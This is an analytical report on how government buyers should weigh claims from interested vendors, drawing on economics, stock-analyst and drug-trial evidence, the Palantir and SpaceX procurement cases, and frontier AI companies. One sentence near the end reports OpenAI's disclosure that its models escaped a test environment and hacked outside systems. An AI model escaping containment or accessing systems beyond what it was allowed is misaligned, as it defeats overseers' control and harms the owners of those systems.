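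*Testimony and Argument* (2013), by the psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Mike Oaksford and Adam Harris, gives a Bayesian account in which the reliability of the source and the content of the message together determine how far a listener should change their mind. On this account, the strength of an appeal to the speaker's interest depends on how much that interest raises the chance of a false claim, so such appeals are neither valid nor fallacious as a type.

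The two accounts agree on most cases, and on the important point that bias does not show a claim to be false. They differ over what makes a criticism good. Walton's critic has to ask the right questions and remain open to the answers, but has no rule for weighing them. The Bayesian account supplies that rule, but it requires probabilities that the official may have to guess. It seems the better guide to how much to believe, though Walton's is better at identifying one abuse, in which an official uses a company's interest as an excuse not to look at its evidence.

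Both allow a distinction between testimony and argument. If a company says only that its software works, the official is relying on the company's word, and the company's interest is relevant. If the company hands over the software and the official's own engineers find its flaws, the official no longer needs the company's word. Most cases lie in between. A company's test report may contain nothing false but omit the tests that went badly, and the official has to rely on the company to disclose them.

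### What economists expect interested parties to reveal

The likelihood ratio in the example was an assumption. Economists have tried to work out what interested parties would say if they chose their words strategically and their listeners knew it.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They showed that the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The report can be more informative when the two want more similar outcomes.

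Their best-known example can be applied to a budget decision. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100. The official wants to spend exactly what it is worth, and the company wants the official to spend 10 more. The official cannot rely on exact figures from the company, because if the official believed them, the company would add 10, and if the official subtracted 10, the company would add more.

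But the company can credibly say whether the value is above or below 30. An official who hears "below" will spend 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" will spend 65. A company whose technology is worth exactly 30 wants the official to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Companies whose technology is worth less prefer 15 and those whose technology is worth more prefer 65, so none has a reason to lie. If the company wanted the official to spend 25 or more above the true value, nothing it said would be informative.

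A seller who wants the sale whether or not the product works is harder to believe. If certain words persuaded officials to buy, every such seller would use them, and officials would learn to ignore them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* notes only that a fully informative outcome is possible even when two parties' interests coincide completely. The listener still has to believe that they do.

Few vendors' statements are pure cheap talk, because a false one may lead to a lawsuit, a contract penalty or the loss of later customers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one extreme of a continuum. The other extreme is checkable statements that nobody can fake. When lying is costly but possible, the model predicts that senders will exaggerate and listeners will allow for it. Some information still gets through, but less at the top of the scale, where senders with quite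 different products all make the highest claim. A long-range forecast is close to cheap talk, while a capability claim about a product already on sale is much closer to the checkable extreme.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed that other extreme in 1981. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman ends up revealing everything, including the unfavourable data.

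Suppose five companies have test scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the official knows that all five took the test. If none publishes, the official will assume that each has the average score of 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The official then knows that a silent company has 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 2, so the company with 3 publishes too. The company with 2 then publishes to avoid being taken for the worst. The official learns every score without trusting any company, by assuming the worst about those that stay silent.

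This result fails if the official does not know whether the information exists, because the official cannot then tell a company that never ran a test from one that ran it and hid the score. If a company runs twenty tests and the official knows of only three, the company can mislead the official while publishing only true results. The result may also fail if disclosure would harm the company or others, for example because a full report would help competitors or criminals.

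The official must also be sceptical enough, and people often aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of the game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders judged the receivers accurately on average, and those who expected less suspicion of silence withheld more.

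Competition gives each company a reason to expose the others' exaggerations. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether this protects a listener who can verify the information. A sophisticated official who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition, since the steps above work with a single company. For an official who lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

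Rival vendors often fail this last condition. Two companies bidding for the same contract both want the government to believe that the technology works and is worth buying. Each has a reason to reveal defects particular to the other's product, but not defects that both products share. To hear about shared defects, an official would have to ask someone who gains if the government buys nothing or buys something else.

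### Lying, optimism and selection

A company that makes a false claim may be lying or may believe it, as many people on both sides of FCS believed in its schedule. Engineers who have spent years on a system tend to think well of it, and a company is likely to promote the people who do. Claims made out of sincere optimism and claims meant to deceive can have the same likelihood ratio, so the difference may not matter when deciding what to believe today.

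Whether a company is lying or sincerely mistaken matters for what the official does next. The threat of a penalty will discourage a company from making a claim it knows is false, but will have much less effect on a company that is convinced its claim is true. A company's willingness to risk its own money is good evidence that it believes its claim, but only indirect evidence that the claim is true.

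A buyer can also end up with an overly optimistic claim when every seller is honest and, on average, unbiased, because the most attractive claim is likely to be one with a large error in that direction. Suppose four companies estimate the cost of a job that will really cost $100 million, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the lowest estimate always wins, the winning estimate will average about $79 million. With ten companies, it will average about $69 million.

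Economists call this the winner's curse, usually when discussing auctions that the highest bidder wins. Milgrom showed that winning such an auction is "bad news" about the value of the prize. Winning with a low bid is especially bad news, since it implies that none of the competitors thought the prize was worth even a moderate amount. The same thing can happen with technical promises when a government chooses the team with the boldest design. An official should then discount even an honest winner's promise because of how the government chose the winner, and should discount it more when there were more bidders.

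### Stock analysts and the investors who read them

Stock ratings are an unusually good test of whether people allow for a source's interest, because analysts use a standard scale, from "strong buy" to "strong sell", and researchers can see how investors trade afterwards. All analysts at brokerage firms have a reason to be positive, since any investor can act on advice to buy but mostly only current owners can act on advice to sell. Analysts have a further reason if their bank helps the company they are rating issue shares or bonds, in which case economists call them "affiliated".

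Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, matched analysts' stock recommendations from late 1993 to 2002 with trading records from the New York Stock Exchange. They counted trades below $20,000 as small investors' trades, mostly by individuals, and trades above $50,000 as large investors' trades, mostly by institutions. Fewer than 5 percent of the recommendations were to sell. On a scale from 1 for "strong sell" to 5 for "strong buy", unaffiliated analysts' recommendations averaged 3.76, and affiliated analysts' averaged about a quarter of a point higher.

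Over one year, a portfolio that took the affiliated analysts' recommendations at face value earned 17.8 percent less than expected given the market's performance, while one that did the same with unaffiliated analysts' recommendations earned 4.5 percent less than expected.

Large investors traded as if every recommendation were one step lower. They bought after "strong buy", did nothing unusual after "buy" and sold after "hold". They discounted positive advice further when the analyst was affiliated. Small investors bought after both "strong buy" and "buy", did nothing after "hold" and reacted no less positively to affiliated analysts. *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007), the published version, reports the same pattern.

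Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated, but that cannot explain why they took "hold" at face value, since anyone who followed the recommendations could see that analysts hardly ever advised selling. They also showed no special interest in analysts whose firms never underwrote securities, although these firms were easy to identify. It is less certain that large investors were reasoning about incentives, because they had more information of their own and may have relied less on analysts for that reason.

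The large investors kept the order of the analysts' recommendations but read each one as a step less favorable than it was worded. A buyer should treat a source that exaggerates by a fairly steady amount the same way. "Hold" was useful to the investors because it came from an analyst who had a reason to be positive and still did not say "buy". They could correct the recommendations this way because they had thousands of comparable ones to learn from. An official hearing a company's first claim about a new technology has no such record, so moving the claim "down one step" would be a guess.

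Competition did not correct the bias either. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated recommendations were more inflated for stocks that more analysts covered.

The same researchers later asked whether analysts believed their own advice. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should both recommend its shares and forecast high earnings. In an early version of *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts gave more positive recommendations than unaffiliated ones but more pessimistic forecasts. The affiliated analysts with the most positive recommendations also gave the most negative forecasts. This is hard to explain as sincere optimism, and the researchers concluded that deliberate distortion was common. Comparing what a source tells different audiences helps separate sincere optimism from deliberate distortion,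 but only if the source has made statements to more than one audience.

### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on how interest affects technical results. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. They combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

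Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports that industry-sponsored studies found favourable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The estimate for results about harm was 1.37, but it came from only four papers and its interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show a difference.

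The reviewers found no difference between industry trials and other trials in how well they assigned patients at random, followed them up or reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Industry trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks could not explain.

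A company can tilt a result in many ways before or after the stage those checks examine. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several that the reviewers noted, including how a company frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and words the conclusion. A carefully run trial can still compare a new drug with a weak alternative. A company can also leave a trial unpublished, and inspecting the published trials won't reveal it.

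The review rated the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low, so its senior author, Lisa Bero, seems to have gone too far in calling the evidence of bias "definitive". Companies may also pay mainly for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work, which would be an innocent explanation for at least part of the difference.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials give a favourable result for 80 percent of those that do and 20 percent of those that don't. Half of independent trials will then be favourable, and a favourable result will have a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. If industry trials are favourable 1.27 times as often, about 64 percent of them will give a favourable result.

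If the whole difference comes from trials making ineffective drugs look good, the likelihood ratio of a favourable industry trial falls to 1.7, but if it comes entirely from companies testing better drugs, the ratio is still 4 and readers should not discount the trial. The figure of 1.27 is consistent with both explanations. The reviewers also found that results and conclusions agreed only 0.83 times as often in industry studies as in others. Choosing better drugs would not obviously cause that, so it is evidence that at least some of the difference is bias.

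More recent figures show the same problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsorship. The results usually favoured the sponsor, in 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

### How doctors read the funding line

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors discount industry trials and whether good methods prevent this. They approached 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part, according to a summary by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study. Each doctor read summaries of three invented trials of drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the methods between low, medium and high. They also varied the funding line. Some summaries named the National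 Institutes of Health, a US government agency, some named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author, and some had no funding line.

The doctors recognised good methods and gave them a great deal of weight. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a high-quality trial as after a medium-quality one. But naming a company as the funder lowered those odds by about a third compared with naming no funder, and the odds for a company-funded trial were about half those for an NIH-funded one. The doctors marked down industry trials at every level of quality, including the most rigorous.

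Other experiments have not found this. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial among general practitioners published in 2014, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a 2019 trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosure made no difference to how credible they thought a study was. Doctors may differ in how much they discount industry-funded studies, or the effect may depend on how the summary presents the funding.

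Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned by their result. They thought a trial's rigour should be "a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, 2012). The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, agreed in an editorial that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the information in the full report. A comment published by NEJM (2012) agreed only in part and defended the doctors' caution.

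The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains how that caution could be rational. A reader cannot see whether a company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired someone else to write the paper. If these practices are more common in industry research, a doctor should trust it less even when the visible methods are excellent. But the article also points out that a list of scandals does not show how much more common the practices are, so a doctor cannot use it to work out how much to discount the research.

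Cochrane's later finding strengthens the case for some discount. It suggests that the methods described in a report do not reveal all the bias, so Drazen's advice may not be enough. The case for a large discount is much weaker, because a doctor who refuses to act on a big, careful trial may leave patients without a drug that works.

When the summary named a company, the doctors also rated the methods as less rigorous, which is hard to defend on any view because the methods were the same. Someone who does this and then lowers their confidence again because of the funding counts the same reason for doubt twice. An official could easily make this mistake when reading a vendor's own test report.

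## Which true vendor claims did government buyers doubt?

In the early 2010s, parts of the US government doubted or set aside claims by Palantir and SpaceX that later evidence largely supported. But Palantir's broadest claim was still unproven years after the Army bought its software, and SpaceX was badly wrong about dates.

### What Palantir offered and what soldiers said about it

Army intelligence analysts in Afghanistan had to search many separate databases to answer questions such as who was planting bombs along a road. The Army was developing its own system for this, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), which combined commercial and government software and drew on more than 600 sources of information. Palantir, a software company founded in 2004 with early money from the CIA's venture capital arm, already sold a product called Gotham that did part of the same job. Gotham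 combined data from different sources so that analysts could search it and see the connections.

In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, a senior intelligence officer in Afghanistan, asked for a better analytical tool. According to Palantir's *Complaint* (2016) in its lawsuit against the Army, a staff member proposed buying the company's product, Gotham. Other units were already using Gotham, but the managers of DCGS-A, the Army's own system, rejected the idea because they expected to field a "cloud" version of DCGS-A within months. A year later the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that this work "considerably lags the expectations that the Army created".

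Palantir's complaint is one side's account, so it also needs some discounting. It probably overstates the Army's spending on DCGS-A, which it puts at nearly $6 billion. *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software* (2013), a Military.com article about a GAO report, gives about $6 billion as the amount spent on all the services' versions together.

Better evidence came from the 82nd Airborne Division, which asked for Gotham in late 2011 after losing soldiers to roadside bombs. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the division's officers wrote that the software had cut some analyses from several days to a few hours. Army headquarters resisted, and one officer replied that "Palantir actually works", according to a second Washington Times article (2012). These officers had nothing to sell and were pressing for a product that some of their superiors did not want to buy. The division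 eventually got it and reported a 12 percent increase in bombs found and cleared in the first three months of 2012. That figure is much weaker evidence, since the number of bombs or patrols may also have changed.

### The withdrawn test report

In February 2012 General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army's test command to assess Gotham. In April the command issued a report that recommended installing more Palantir servers in Afghanistan. According to Palantir, 96 of the 100 people surveyed agreed that the software was effective in supporting their mission. In May the command issued a new version that left out the recommendation and some of the praise, and recipients were later told in a memo to destroy the original.

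An Army investigation found no improper influence. According to The Washington Times in November 2012, it also recorded that the Army's intelligence directorate, which backed DCGS-A, had complained about the server recommendation the day before a test official said he was rescinding the report. Representative Duncan Hunter, a critic of DCGS-A, said the investigation's conclusion did not fit its evidence. The U.S. Army (2014) said the test command had wanted the report to reflect Palantir's strengths and weaknesses properly. The head of the command does not seem to have been protecting DCGS-A, since he signed a highly critical memo about it in August 2012, which The Washington Times obtained.

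For the original report, the testers surveyed people who had used Gotham but did not compare it with the Army's system, DCGS-A, on the same tasks. Their survey was strong evidence that analysts found Gotham useful, but it provided little evidence about whether Gotham could replace DCGS-A.

DCGS-A had its own test that year, and *Distributed Common Ground System* (2012), a review by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, found it not effective, not suitable for field use and not able to survive cyberattacks. Reboots or failures interrupted analysts on important tasks every eight hours on average. Much of the trouble arose because the software that combined reports was in a top-secret enclave, while most of the reports were on a less secret network. The Army removed the enclave, and DOT&E judged the remaining system at least as good as what soldiers already had.

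DCGS-A continued to improve. DOT&E's *DCGS-A* (2016) reports that the system had become more reliable, although users with heavy workloads still had to reboot about every 20 hours. In a later DOT&E test report, a brigade commander credited DCGS-A with helping to produce useful intelligence in hours instead of days or weeks. The 82nd Airborne had said something similar about Gotham.

The Army also had technical reasons for caution. Major General Harold Greene, an acquisition official, estimated that Gotham performed 8 to 10 percent of the functions DCGS-A needed, according to The Washington Times (2013). The manager of DCGS-A said that the two systems structured their data differently and that fixing this would take fundamental changes. GAO found that Special Operations Command had worked around the problem by giving users a simple way to move data between the systems. Greene's estimate is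 compatible with the soldiers' praise, because Gotham may have been good at the few things that analysts in Afghanistan needed most.

### What the courts decided

In 2014 the Army began planning a second version of DCGS-A. Palantir told it to buy the core of the system on the commercial market at a fixed price and add whatever else it needed. But in its requests for information, the Army mostly asked companies about their experience managing software development, according to the trial judge's ruling in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (Horn, 2016).

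Army staff noted that the "vast majority" of companies responding to the first request favoured hiring a lead systems integrator. Companies that hope to be hired as integrators have an interest in giving this advice. The Army then planned to hire one contractor as architect, developer and integrator and to reimburse its costs, much as it had in FCS.

Two studies done for the Army, one by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and one by the Army's own systems analysts, favoured a hybrid of commercial software and custom additions. In July 2015 the Army nevertheless concluded that it could not buy the new version as a commercial product, because three features were not on the market. It gave no supporting analysis. It also labelled Palantir's answer to the second request "non-responsive", the only one of 43 answers to be marked that way. Palantir had left some questions unanswered because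 it thought they were relevant only to custom development.

GAO denied Palantir's protest in May 2016, and the company sued the next month. Under a 1994 law, an agency must use its market research to determine whether commercial products meet its needs, could be modified to meet them, or could meet them if the agency reasonably changed its requirements. Judge Horn ruled that the Army had not done this and barred it from awarding the contract until it did. The Federal Circuit agreed in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). Schooner, in *Commercial Products and Services*, thought the decision seemed to give this old duty new urgency.

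The Federal Circuit found only that the Army had repeated notice that a commercial product might work and had dismissed the possibility with very little explanation. Neither court decided that Gotham was better than DCGS-A or that it could meet all the Army's requirements. The Federal Circuit judges wrote, "We are not suggesting that the Army must choose Palantir", so the Army was still free to doubt Palantir's claim once it had investigated the claim.

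### What the Army later bought

In 2018 the Army had soldiers try competing products from Palantir and Raytheon, a large defence contractor, for use in battalions. Palantir won the following year. Users found the new software friendly and useful, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2019). The data from the first phase of testing were too poor to judge either product's performance, but DOT&E thought other tests made up for this.

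The Army also chose Palantir for the next stage, a central store that would take in data from hundreds of sources. This stage was closer to the claim in Palantir's lawsuit that it had "developed a technology that solves the needs of DCGS". The results so far are less impressive. According to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2023), developmental tests after the contract award did not satisfactorily show that the system could take in, standardise and connect intelligence data. In an October 2022 trial, it had limited ability to import data from the required sources, although there were signs that its analytical tools might work well with an adequate database. The Army had not collected the data needed to measure the importing or the tools properly.

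By 2012, good evidence supported Palantir's narrower claim that analysts could find and connect information faster with Gotham. Later tests make the Army's doubts about moving large amounts of data between systems look more reasonable.

### What Falcon 9 cost to develop

Palantir's lead lawyer had also represented SpaceX in a 2014 protest against the Air Force, according to Defense News' *Judge Rules in Favor of Palantir in Lawsuit Against US Army*. SpaceX's best-known disputed claim was Musk's statement, in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, that the company had developed its Falcon 9 rocket from nothing in four and a half years for just over $300 million.

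NASA compared this with the predictions of its own cost model, which estimates a vehicle's cost from its weight, its design and how it is developed. The model's database contained no commercial projects. NASA made its first estimates in late 2010 and early 2011, and revised them after staff visited SpaceX. The estimates below are from NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011). SpaceX's costs are from a NASA market assessment quoted in Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*.

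| Figure | Vehicles included | Cost (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, NASA's usual approach | 1 | 3,977 |
| First estimate, more commercial approach | 1 | 1,695 |
| Revised estimate, contract reimbursing costs | 2 | 1,383 |
| Revised estimate, fixed-price contract | 2 | 443 |
| SpaceX's cost for Falcon 9 | – | about 300 |
| SpaceX's cost including the earlier Falcon 1 | – | about 390 |

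NASA verified that SpaceX was right about what it had spent. The usual comparison, between $4 billion and $300 million or $390 million, is less informative. The $4 billion was an estimate of what Falcon 9 would have cost if NASA had developed it in the traditional way, which nobody was proposing, and it relied on poor inputs. After the visit, NASA allowed for more parts taken from Falcon 1 or bought off the shelf, and corrected errors such as counting some structural weight as electronics. The highest estimate then fell by about two-thirds, even though the new one included an extra test vehicle.

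About half of the remaining gap between the two revised estimates exists because the fixed-price figure leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected problems. The other half comes from assuming that a fixed-price developer would have stable requirements, a leaner organisation and no government oversight. NASA already knew SpaceX's actual cost when it revised the estimates, so the model was not independently tested by producing a figure, $443 million, close to that cost.

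NASA did not analyse in detail why SpaceX had spent so much less than the first estimates. SpaceX credited its small workforce, its efficient use of facilities and its practice of doing work itself, since it estimated that each dollar of work sent to a subcontractor ended up costing $3 to $5. The workforce numbers supported SpaceX's account of its costs. But the explanations still came mostly from SpaceX, and NASA also had an interest in the result because it had helped pay for the rocket.

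### How others received SpaceX's claims

Most of the recorded doubts concerned what SpaceX and similar companies would do next. GAO's *Medium Launch Transition Strategy Leverages Ongoing Investments but Is Not Without Risk* (November 2010) warned that NASA might face a gap in medium-sized rockets, because it was retiring one and had not certified a comparable replacement. NASA's inspector general thought reliable, competitively priced commercial rockets were unlikely to be ready in time for one science mission. In a paper for an October 2011 hearing, the House Science Committee (2011) quoted an earlier expert panel's warning that commercial companies might fail to deliver a way to carry astronauts.

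The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the government on space, was sceptical of the business case for private crew flights. NASA had paid for the corporation's study, but NASA Watch's *Commercial Crew Market Study Generates Small Firestorm* reported that a NASA spokesman said the study was of "limited use" because it contained no private data from the companies. In SpaceNews, companies objected that the Aerospace Corporation typically based its models on the historical costs of government systems. Their criticism was fair, but they also wanted the business.

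Government cost estimates erred in both directions. Clark (2011) reports in *Auditors to NASA* that in August 2011 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found NASA's estimates for its planned giant rocket too optimistic. In the same period, NASA's first estimates for Falcon 9 were far too high. Raising every cost estimate would therefore have made the figures for NASA's rocket more accurate and those for Falcon 9 less accurate.

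The armed forces took longer to buy from SpaceX. *National Security Space Launch Cost* (Sousa, 2025) reports that they awarded the company its first contract in their main launch programme in April 2016, and that this was the programme's first competitive fixed-price award in over a decade. In 2011 the programme had adopted a strategy that relied partly on long-term commitments and steady production, which may explain the delay without any disbelief in SpaceX's claims.

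SpaceX's schedules deserved a heavy discount. Its 2006 agreement with NASA called for the last demonstration of cargo delivery in 2009. In May 2011 SpaceX told Congress it was "on track" to supply the space station, but its first cargo capsule to the station did not launch until 22 May 2012, according to NASA's history of the cargo programme. In April 2011 the company announced a larger rocket, Falcon Heavy, which it expected to launch in about 2013 but which first flew in February 2018.

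Falcon Heavy did work, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the whole announcement because of SpaceX's earlier delays. But the rocket was late, so it would also have been a mistake to plan a 2013 mission around it. Officials need to keep separate records of how a company's capability, cost and schedule claims turn out. If a company usually delivers several years late, officials can add several years to its next date without doubting the technology more.

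### What should have changed a fair doubter's mind

By early 2012 an Army official could have learned a lot about Gotham without trusting Palantir. Special operations forces and the Marines were using it, and many Army analysts had tried it. The National Assessment Group, set up by the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had also evaluated it, and a Senate committee called that assessment "very positive", according to The Washington Times in December 2012. The official could also have timed analysts working on the same problem with Gotham and with the Army's own system. Palantir counted 28 requests for its software from Army units by 2015, but these were not 28 independent pieces of evidence, because units heard about the software from one another and units that disliked it had no reason to write.

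Falcon 9 had flown twice by the end of 2010, and NASA could inspect SpaceX's accounts. SpaceX had also risked its own money, investing $454 million from 2006 to 2011 alongside $396 million from NASA's cargo programme, according to Zapata's figures. Palantir had likewise offered a fixed price, so it would have paid for any overruns itself.

FCS offered doubters no comparable evidence, because its technologies were immature and the government reimbursed its contractors' costs. An official who asked whether each of the three companies had a working product and was willing to bear losses would have treated them very differently, even though all three stood to profit.

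The records also don't show that officials doubted Palantir or SpaceX mainly because the companies stood to profit. Army officials objected to the limited functions and data structure of Palantir's Gotham, and some had their own programme to defend. The high cost estimates for Falcon 9 came from a model built on government projects. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that officials can wrongly doubt a vendor that stands to profit than that they go wrong by discounting its claims for that reason.

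### The problem of choosing cases with hindsight

We chose Palantir and SpaceX because we know that much of what they claimed was true. Cases chosen this way can show that buyers can doubt true claims, but not how often they do. FCS has the opposite problem, because people remember it for its failure.

If officials hear 100 claims, give each a 10 percent chance of being true, and 10 turn out to be true, their estimate was exactly right for the group as a whole. A critic could still write at length about the 10 true claims they doubted.

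The problem is worse when some outcomes are never known. Suppose 8 of the 10 companies with true claims find another customer and prove their claims, but only 20 of the 90 with false claims get far enough to fail in public. Of the 28 claims with known outcomes, 8 (29 percent) would be true. The officials would look much too sceptical even though their 10 percent estimate was correct.

A fair sample would have to start from a complete list of claims made before anyone knew the outcome, such as the 43 responses to the Army's second request for information or all the proposals for NASA's cargo programme. The NASA list would include Rocketplane Kistler, which the agency also funded but which never got past the early stages. Researchers would need to define success for each claim, find out how likely officials thought it was at the time, and count claims about capability, cost and schedule separately.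 Where possible, people who did not know the vendor's name should judge the results.

Claims that the government rejected would be the hardest to check, because many of the products would never be finished or tested. A government that wanted to know how often it wrongly rejected claims could pay for trials of a few rejected products, chosen at random.

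## How closely does a frontier AI company resemble a lead systems integrator?

An official who hears from an AI company can't yet know whether it will turn out like Boeing on Future Combat Systems (FCS) or like SpaceX. Several critics have argued that AI companies' finances are reason enough for suspicion. Their argument will be familiar to anyone who remembers FCS, though it doesn't depend on that programme.

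### The sceptics' argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive as soon as 2027. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Two months later Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Kannegieter pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this forecast, and wrote that "financial incentives to increase AI hype demand intense scrutiny". Kannegieter also warned that leaders who expected a race for AGI to end within a few years could justify almost anything to win it.

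Other critics applied the argument to the whole industry. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, wrote that investment in AI companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote that companies like OpenAI had made the term AGI central to their marketing. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, republished a commentary, *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), that blamed the companies' public statements for the sense that AGI was imminent. The commentary cited a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that entry-level jobs would soon shrink dramatically, and said the net result was more users, data and revenue for the companies.

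The critics also complained that nobody agrees on what AGI is. Salvaggio contrasted Amodei's definition, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with that of Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found the excitement suspicious partly because the definitions were "all over the map". This seems to us the critics' most durable point, since a company that never defined what its forecast meant can always say it came true.

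Their technical arguments have held up less well. Kannegieter's article, which was mostly about these, argued that language models "can't reason". It cited as evidence that GPT-4 got no more than 10 percent of calculations right once the numbers reached five digits, and that the best model scored 43 percent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 percent. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

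Salvaggio cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This was weaker evidence against the companies' predicted dates for AGI than it seemed, because the companies could also change their approach.

The critics were right about the incentives in 2024 and 2025, but the technology still improved much faster than Kannegieter expected. Knowing that someone would profit from a forecast did not help readers judge how quickly models would learn to reason. None of this proves that AGI will arrive in 2027.

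The CNAS commentary has held up better because its main recommendation does not depend on AGI being far away. It recommends that policy focus on how people deploy AI, not on an undefined milestone. Other CNAS researchers have since urged Washington to act on OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside systems, so the think tank does not treat everything an AI company says about its models as marketing.

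### Point by point

The answer to whether AI companies resemble Boeing depends on whether outsiders can use the model in question.

| | FCS | AI model on public sale | Unreleased model or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and when? | The Army, during development | Customers, as they use it | Mostly investors, in advance |
| Who defines the need? | The Army, with Boeing working out the details | The developer, for a broad market | The developer |
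| Who tests? | Boeing was to lead the early tests | The developer and anyone else who wants to | The developer and any testers it invites |
| Can outsiders use it? | No | Yes | No |
| Can rivals expose a false claim? | Hardly, once Boeing had the contract | Yes | Seldom before release |
| Who loses if the claim is false? | Mostly the government | The developer, and customers until they cancel | Investors, and any government that acted on it |

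The Army paid for FCS while Boeing was still developing it, and the system had no other buyer. OpenAI had already built GPT-6 Astra when it announced the model, and was about to offer it to ChatGPT subscribers and businesses. An agency that finds such a model disappointing can stop paying for it or switch to a competitor, without having to cover what the developer spent.

Investors' position is more like the Army's. They pay for models that do not exist yet, so a company can profit from a forecast years before anyone can check it. Boeing could similarly earn most of its fee before the Army saw what the prototypes could do.

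Outsiders can also repeat a company's tests on a public model. Epoch AI, a research institute that evaluates AI models, did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It compared its results with the scores that seven developers had published for one leading model each, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Chance could explain all of the differences. Six of the seven companies reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, but by our calculation the average gap across all seven was about one percentage point. Epoch AI's margin of error was too wide to rule out small exaggerations, though few buyers would care about a point or two. The comparison covers a single test, and the companies knew that others could repeat it, which is probably one reason the scores were accurate.

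An accurate score can still give the wrong idea of how useful a model is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that led its general index of AI capabilities. A government agency could do the same with its own work. *DoD's AI Balancing Act* describes companies that marketed language models to the military as immediate replacements for intelligence analysts. Panter, who wrote it, considers such claims debatable, since models make things up and the Defense Department often lacks the large, clean datasets they need. The public cannot check these claims because the work is secret, but the department can, by giving a model and a team of analysts the same old cases and comparing their answers.

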